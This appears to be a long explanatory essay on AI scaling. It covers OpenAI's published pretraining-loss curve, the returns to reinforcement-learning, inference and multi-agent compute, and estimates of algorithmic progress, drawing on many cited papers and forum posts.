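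The most striking results are mathematical. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it got answers to long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in a similar way at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. No one predicted the earlier abilities from the loss either, and Pachocki matched them to loss values after the models existed.

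It is also unclear how much of the mathematical progress came from the lower loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi accepts Pachocki's account but points out that everything else about the models was improving over the same period. A model that solves open problems has been through a great deal of post-training, and the 0.76 describes only the base model.

The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, apart from a drop for the much larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2. It is lower still for an internal model that OpenAI hasn't released.

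In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the new pace, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the old pace.

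### What caused the fall in 2026

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI automating the work, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's latest models. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offered a similar explanation from public information and criticised METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more chips than its earlier runs had used. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three to four months, so there was time for another scale-up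 in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

On gw's account, part of the steep fall came from OpenAI applying two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months, so the decline should slow once that backlog is used up. METR's second line covers less than a year, which is too short to tell a backlog from a lasting change of pace. gw is guessing at OpenAI's schedule, but the explanation is consistent with the company's own and doesn't require AI to have sped up the research very much.

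Neither account separates the effect of more compute from that of better methods. The chart plots loss against time, and Raschka would like it to plot loss against training FLOP instead. Without the FLOP figures, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the losses follow a scaling law or work out how much compute each improvement took.

### Doubts about the series

The test set is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's internal code that the company keeps out of training. Private code is a sensible choice because a model is less likely to have memorised it than text from the public web, and Pachocki chose it because the company relies on it most. But it is only one kind of text, and *Paloma*, a benchmark from Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), measures loss separately across many kinds because results on one may not carry over to others. Putting more code in the training mix would lower a model's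 loss on OpenAI's test without necessarily improving the model at anything else.

The set is also small, which adds noise, but some of that noise cancels out in comparisons between models because every model predicts the same code. The greater risk is that a small sample of one company's code isn't representative even of code in general.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) with GPT-4o in 2024 could also have distorted the curve. Log-perplexity is averaged per token, so it depends on token length. If the new tokenizer divided the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, it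 could have hidden real progress during the flat stretch after GPT-4. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the company changed tokenizers again.

The floor matters more for the question of compute. Pachocki's list of weaknesses in Mint's *Explained* includes the fact that nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible on this code. It can't be zero, because no model could predict every line a programmer will write. The effect of the floor is easy to see by borrowing the exponent of 0.178 from Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla formula, although that comes from different text. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would correspond to the following increases in effective compute:

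| Assumed floor | Reducible loss before and after | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.76 | 3× |
| 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.26 | 13× |
| 0.65 | 0.26 to 0.11 | 125× |

So the same measured improvement could represent half an order of magnitude of effective compute or two orders of magnitude. The closer the floor is, the more compute each further 0.01 of improvement requires. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger increases in ability. That may be right, but it makes the number hard to use as a measure of distance.

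Comparisons between companies are harder still. Microsoft avoided the usual problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own code with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte, which measures prediction error per byte of text instead of per token.

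Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve two weeks after Pachocki published OpenAI's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows Anthropic's loss also falling over time. This second curve makes it less likely that falling loss is a quirk of OpenAI's test, but it doesn't make the two companies' losses directly comparable.

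### Whether pretraining had stalled

In late 2024, the press began to report that scaling had stopped working. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, took these reports seriously and warned that AI laws relied on an approach that might be reaching its limits. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the reports in February 2025. OpenAI had trained it with far more compute than GPT-4, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

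You's explanation was a shortage of chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step in the old pattern, would have needed at least 200,000 and probably more. The run could have occupied half of the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and answering users. Meanwhile, researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models after pretraining.

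OpenAI's loss series mostly supports this explanation. Its main models barely improved at prediction from 2023 to late 2025, so there was a pause. But GPT-4.5, which got a large increase in compute, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later. The loss fell when OpenAI scaled up pretraining, and it fell again when large runs resumed in 2026. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because the lower loss helped less than the gains available from post-training.

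Models have improved substantially without much change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* shows the same pattern across the industry. The best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Reasoning models appeared around that time, which was in the middle of the years when OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat.

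## Compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering

Reasoning models such as o3 got their extra ability from compute used after pretraining, partly for reinforcement learning and partly for answering questions (inference).

### How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

The method needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with a known result or code that has to pass tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version, which repeats four steps:

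1. The model receives 48 maths problems and writes 16 separate attempts at each one. An attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before the solution.
2. A program checks each answer and assigns a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The computer subtracts the average reward for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts were right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25.
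4. The computer adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The model can learn to reason without being shown how. If attempts that include checking a result succeed more often, training makes checking more common. But the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every attempt then scores the same as the average. A model therefore needs harder problems as it improves, and Khatri and colleagues dropped problems once their model solved them 90% of the time.

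Reinforcement learning also extracts little information from its compute. In pretraining, the model gets an error to learn from on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 12,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But it can help the model find methods that go beyond its training text.

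### Three ways to spend compute on an answer

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to let the model write more before it answers. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. The model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can't work through a problem with many dependent steps in a single token. Writing the steps down lets it build on earlier results and go back when one looks wrong. In the example Ord examined, reinforcement learning let a model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and the longer reasoning accounted for most of the improvement.

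A second way is to try many times and keep the best attempt, which requires a way to tell which one is best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in 100. More attempts don't help if the chance of success on each one is zero.

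The third way is to run several agents that share what they find. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, for instance writing code, running it and reading the result. Sharing lets agents build on each other's partial successes, which independent attempts cannot do.

### What the o1 and o3 curves showed

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One plotted accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute, and both gave roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. As Ord reads the charts, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80%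 would take 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

A later OpenAI chart is consistent with this. Across o1 and o3, reinforcement-learning compute grew roughly 10,000-fold and accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the two slopes would imply if o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning.

Ord then compared the scaling of reinforcement learning and inference with the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute behind each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Earlier estimates put the equivalent increase in inference compute at about 1,000-fold. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching one such step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

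This argument has many steps and rests on a few points from charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. The first step, that reinforcement learning had the shallower slope in OpenAI's early models, is much better supported than the last.

### Larger experiments on reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, ran the first large public study of the question. They spent more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

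pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has reached half of its total gain. B sets how steep the curve is. For the team's best recipe, B was about 2, so the model would reach 90% of that gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

In the largest run, which used 100,000 chip-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. But Grok 4's training used over 2,000 times as many chip-hours.

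The ceiling depends on the method and the model. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer reasoning also raised it but slowed early progress. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. A developer that reaches the ceiling can therefore raise it by going back to pretraining, so pretraining and reinforcement learning partly complement each other.

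Several teams in 2026 fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale instead of an S-curve, because most runs stop well before the curve flattens. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both shapes fit the measured range almost perfectly. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. Doubling compute is a small test for a question about thousandfold increases, since two curves that match over the measured range can still differ completely in where the gains stop.

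### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The effect on overall capability is easier to see across many tests than on one maths exam. A single benchmark is a poor measure over several years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to get around this. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

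score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula contains no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force capability to rise over time.

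The published index is C on a more convenient scale. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A gain of 22 points, the gap between GPT-4o and o3, takes about 19 months at the faster rate and almost four years at the slower one.

The gap reflects more than the effect of reinforcement learning. Developers moved their best people and most of their attention to reasoning models, so non-reasoning models would probably have improved faster if the new method had never worked. Benchmarks also tend to use problems whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning trains on the same kind of problem, so benchmarks may overstate how capable reasoning models are. A single index also can't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude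 models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that used images. Still, the index correlates well with the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, which suggests that it measures more than the ability to do well on tests.

### Whether the gains were cheap

Measured by training compute, they were. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A developer that starts from such a small share can multiply it several times before the total bill changes much:

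| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute, with pretraining as 1 | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2× |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, and if the o1 pattern holds, each tenfold increase brings about the same improvement. The first increase raises total training compute by 9% and the last raises it nearly tenfold, so the early growth can't be repeated.

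Ord thought that by July 2025 xAI could no longer scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total training compute, because a chart from the Grok 4 launch showed reinforcement learning level with pretraining. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, in which Grok 4 took only about 10% more compute than Grok 3. If both had similar pretraining runs, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning to the level on the chart should have added about 80% to the total. The chart may show chip time, which reinforcement learning uses less efficiently, or one of the estimates may be wrong. In October 2025, Ord judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind xAI.

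On Ord's figures, the next jump in compute would bring relatively little improvement if developers used it all for reinforcement learning. Suppose a company starts with equal compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, then multiplies its total by 1,000 to 10,000. If all the new compute goes to reinforcement learning, that part grows 2,000 to 20,000 times, which is worth roughly half to three quarters of a GPT step. The same compute used for pretraining would be worth about two steps, if there were enough data.

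Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of the argument but disputes the figures. They rest on little data, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. The recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of an older standard method. If developers have doubled the slope since o1, the factor of 10,000 falls to 100, the same factor as for inference. Much of the later effort also went into new kinds of tasks, where a developer starts again on the steep part of the curve.

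In November 2026, more than a year after Ord wrote, the capability index was still on its trend of 14 points a year. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell sharply in the same year, so reinforcement learning may not be what caused the rise. But if the phase when reinforcement learning gains took little compute has ended, that hasn't yet slowed progress at the frontier.

### Training compute against inference compute

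Developers pay for a training run once, but for longer reasoning every time the model is used. Ord points out that leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them, so answers that need 30 times as many tokens are a serious expense.

The exchange rate between the two gives a rough break-even point. Take Ord's estimate that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more inference. Following the Chinchilla rule, a run with 100 times the compute produces a model ten times as big, so each token also costs ten times as much. Let T be the original training cost and I the cost of all the answers the model will ever give:

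bigger model: 100T + 10I

longer reasoning: T + 1,000I

The bigger model uses less compute overall once I is more than a tenth of T. This is almost always true for a widely used model, provided the developer can get the chips for the larger training run. For a single very valuable problem, extra inference takes far less compute than training a bigger model.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, is such a case. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 agents solved it in September 2026 after 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens. Even if the model had a trillion active parameters, writing those tokens would take about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than it took to train GPT-3 in 2020. This estimate leaves out the compute the agents used to read files and each other's messages.

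Inference costs also fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Benchmarks may overstate the fall, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on them than in real work. The fall also applies only to what models can already do, so anyone who wants the newest ability still has to pay the full price.

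### Diminishing returns to more agents

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion that a company can't get much more intelligence just by running more copies of a model, despite what the Navier–Stokes result might suggest. He accepts that more agents get through many separate problems faster, but thinks they let the group solve only slightly harder problems.

Naam's argument depends on how fast the returns from adding agents diminish. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows with the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grows with the tenth root. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output, and with anything weaker, each adds less than the last. Naam concludes that the best evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. Some well-known models of AI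 automating AI research assume far better returns, with output at least doubling when the number of researchers doubles.

Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that for Claude Opus 5.5 the biggest gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when given more time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, has no evidence that Navier–Stokes needed 10,000 agents and thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Brown attributes less than 10% of the success to the multi-agent method and most of the rest to the underlying model.

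Speed is still valuable in itself. Ord estimates that the speed of a group of GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. If that held for OpenAI's run, 10,000 agents worked 100 to 630 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed between one and six years for the same work.

Naam's curves don't apply well to problems where success is all or nothing and very unlikely. The returns to independent attempts on such problems are almost proportional. If one attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 1% chance and 1,000 have almost 10%. The returns flatten only when success becomes likely. More attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding on each one, which fits Brown's view that the model deserves most of the credit.

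### What larger teams achieved in 2026

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that communication between agents adds ability. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. Teams of five that shared a log of findings solved 8.0% of games, against 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the team took 33 separate agents and almost five times as many tokens. In one game, all 64 agents that worked alone failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

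Nearly all of this gain came from four of the 25 games, and newer models solve such games easily without a team. But the same approach worked with a stronger model on a research task. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, smaller than the best human version (2,461 bytes) and the best by a single agent (3,160 bytes).

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 100 agents on 12 long tasks, ranging from chip software to formal proofs. Single teams did worse with 100 agents than with 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried them. The gains from adding separate agents levelled off, with the first 50 bringing at least 81% of the gain from 100. Ten separate teams of ten did better than either arrangement, beating 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27%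 on average.

Simple statistics explain most of this. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N attempts averages

mean + standard deviation × a_N

where a_N is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. On a task of classifying the points in a network, one agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Teamwork raised the average by more than the smaller number of attempts took away.

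That is a good reply to the claim that large groups are useless, but not to Naam's main point. In this formula, a_N grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N, which is slower than logarithmic growth. Small teams start from a higher level, but their gains flatten in the same way. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes a physics search whose gains also flattened. On one problem, the best result rose from 7.06 with 5 agents to 10.56 with 18, then only to 10.76 with 48. On another, 5 agents did as well as 48.

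Other studies found no benefit, and the difference seems to depend on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 setups with equal compute and found that extra agents made results worse once a single agent could score above about 45%. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute only matched a single agent on simulated household tasks. Park and colleagues also found that teams had no advantage over separate attempts on computer tasks where agents couldn't reliably tell which partial solution was better. Teams help most when a single agent usually fails, progress is easy to check, and there is enough compute for the agents to coordinate as well as do the task.

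Better training may improve these returns. Most of the teams in these experiments were made up of models trained to work alone, and Anthropic says agents still have trouble treating each other as long-lived peers. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents. In *s$^3$* (2026), models that learned to cooperate through reinforcement learning beat the best of the same number of separate agents, and continued to work in larger groups than they had trained in. Nobody has published a comparable test with thousands of agents, partly because of the cost. Brown said that repeating the Navier–Stokes run at different sizes would be too expensive.

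## How much progress came from better methods and data

OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, roughly divides this 600-fold fall in cost into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data.

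On that guess, methods and data together cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Researchers call such savings software progress, and most published estimates of it are much higher. Some of the difference comes from what each estimate measures, and some from gains that only appear in large training runs.

### Reading a gain off two curves

The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function f. If the old method reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, the new method reaches the same level with

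C / f(C)

Earlier work mostly treated the gain as a single number. Writing it as a function allows it to differ between small and large runs.

Gundlach and colleagues measured it for the biggest change in language modelling of the past decade. Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. The Transformer replaced the summary with attention, which gives the model direct access to all the earlier tokens. The researchers trained small models of both kinds on the same web text and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

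Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. To read off the gain, pick a loss and compare the compute at which each curve reaches it:

| Loss | Above the floor | Transformer needs | LSTM needs | Gain from these curves | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7× | 7.9× |
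| 4.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 25× | 29× |

The last two columns probably differ because the published coefficients are rounded.

The switch to the Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement. The Transformer's curve is steeper on a logarithmic chart, so its advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute. If the two exponents were equal, the curves would be parallel and the gain would be the same at every scale.

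### Two ways to estimate the rate

Most estimates of the yearly rate come from records of past models rather than experiments. One approach is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line through their compute over time. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models from 2023 to 2025 at a dozen levels of an index that averages ten benchmarks. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16× a year, or by about 60× a year in an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted more.

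The individual lines ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The slowest was based on two models released five weeks apart, and the fastest on six models released over seven months. The choice of level can matter even with more data. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to recognise images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, but for 88% accuracy it appeared to halve every three weeks.

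Scher was also measuring catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an ability after someone has demonstrated it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower can train on the leader's outputs.

The other approach is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) started from the Chinchilla loss formula and multiplied parameters and data by efficiency factors that grow at a constant rate each year:

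loss = E + A/(N × q_N)^α + B/(D × q_D)^β

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and q_N and q_D are the efficiency factors. A fit to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of close to 3× a year.

Ho and colleagues used their capability scores instead of loss in 2025:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

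Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimates of k averaged 0.168 across families of Llama models, each of which Meta trained with a single recipe at several sizes. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But k differed between the families, and the gain is 4× with the value from Llama 2 and 20× with the value from Llama 3.1.

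Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a similar method with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated how much the horizon grows with compute within the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 model families, then attributed the rest of its historical growth to software. Their estimate of 3.5× a year includes post-training, but it relies on only those two families.

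| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, recalculated later with more data) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores of the best models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1–50× across Llama families |
| Scher (2025) | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16× median, 60× weighted | 2–200× (80%, around an overall judgement of 20×) |
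| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| Anson Ho of Epoch AI (February 2026) | Judgement covering all training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Forecasters have most often quoted the 2024 estimate of 3× a year, but it describes pretraining before reasoning models existed. Ho, who led that work, now thinks 10× is closer, though he stresses that the evidence is poor and that the number could change from day to day. A simple comparison suggests a lower rate of 2–5× a year, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on the MMLU exam.

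Company estimates may include some double counting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects part of this is already counted in the figures for compute growth. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company could reasonably call that a 1.5× software gain, but an estimate of training compute that assumes 60% utilisation already includes it.

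### The trouble with historical data

Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) identifies a more basic problem with the 2024 study. The study's formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. In reality, methods differ, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well theirs work.

This could bias the estimate either way. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the estimate of software progress is too low, because some of the effect of the methods is attributed to data. If good methods let a company win with less data, the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when data and quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

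Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent β, which measures the benefit of more data, at about 0.37, while the 2024 study got about 0.04 from historical models. If β is too low, improvement that came from more data is attributed to the passage of time, the only other factor left in the formula. Whitfill made a rough calculation that the rate of progress could be nine times too high. Since this applies to the exponential rate, correcting for it would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13×.

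That correction is probably too large. The two exponents could differ for many other reasons, as Whitfill says, and the original researchers attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. Progress of 1.13× a year is also hard to reconcile with the gpt-oss-20b comparison. But the criticism applies to nearly all the estimates in the table, which draw on models whose developers chose the compute. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher sets the compute and the method separately.

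### Rebuilding the gains by experiment

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, replacing one component of a modern model with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Their test model had only 3.6 million parameters.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
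|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

When the researchers combined the changes, the total gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Four of the changes since 2017 should have made the modern Transformer 3.55 times as efficient as an early one, but the measured gain was 1.33×. Going from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a gain of 7.9× instead of the predicted 21.7×. A likely reason is that developers tune the parts of a model to work together, so an old part harms a new model more than it harmed the model it was designed for.

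For changes that couldn't be tested, published estimates of the gains are about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers. Even if these are multiplied together with the gains from the tested changes, the total is about 76×, and 22,000× is almost 300 times as large.

The scaling runs could explain most of that shortfall. An early Transformer had almost the same scaling exponent as a modern one, so the small improvements since 2017 seem to help about equally at every scale. By contrast, if the fitted curves continue to hold, the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grows from 7.9× in a tiny model to more than a thousandfold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

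Switching from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's also helps more in larger runs, because the mismatch between model size and data under Kaplan's rule gets worse as compute grows. Using the published Chinchilla coefficients, Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula that gives a gain of about 1.2× for 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× for 1.3 × 10²² and 18× for 10²⁴. With Epoch AI's corrected coefficients, the 3.7× gain falls to about 2.4×. Both figures assume that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models.

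The full reconstruction for 2023 is:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, mainly mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

In the paper's current version, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues reported a total of 6,930× for the same period in an earlier abstract, with nearly the same share from scale-dependent changes.

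### How far the curves have to stretch

The experiments are far smaller than the runs they are meant to explain. The rule of six gives roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP for the largest LSTM run, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. An LSTM that matched a 2023 Transformer would need over a thousand times the Transformer's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the comparison depends on extrapolating the LSTM curve across eight orders of magnitude with no data.

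Small errors in the slope therefore change the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they let the whole curve move, it ranged from 17× to about 2 million×.

The slope could also be wrong because of tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. With equal effort, LSTMs might scale better than they did here.

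So the total of 3,360× is very uncertain, and its rough agreement with 22,000× does not confirm either number. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is much more certain, because it appears within the range of compute that the experiments covered. The scale-dependent changes also accounted for most of the total in every test of the exponent gap.

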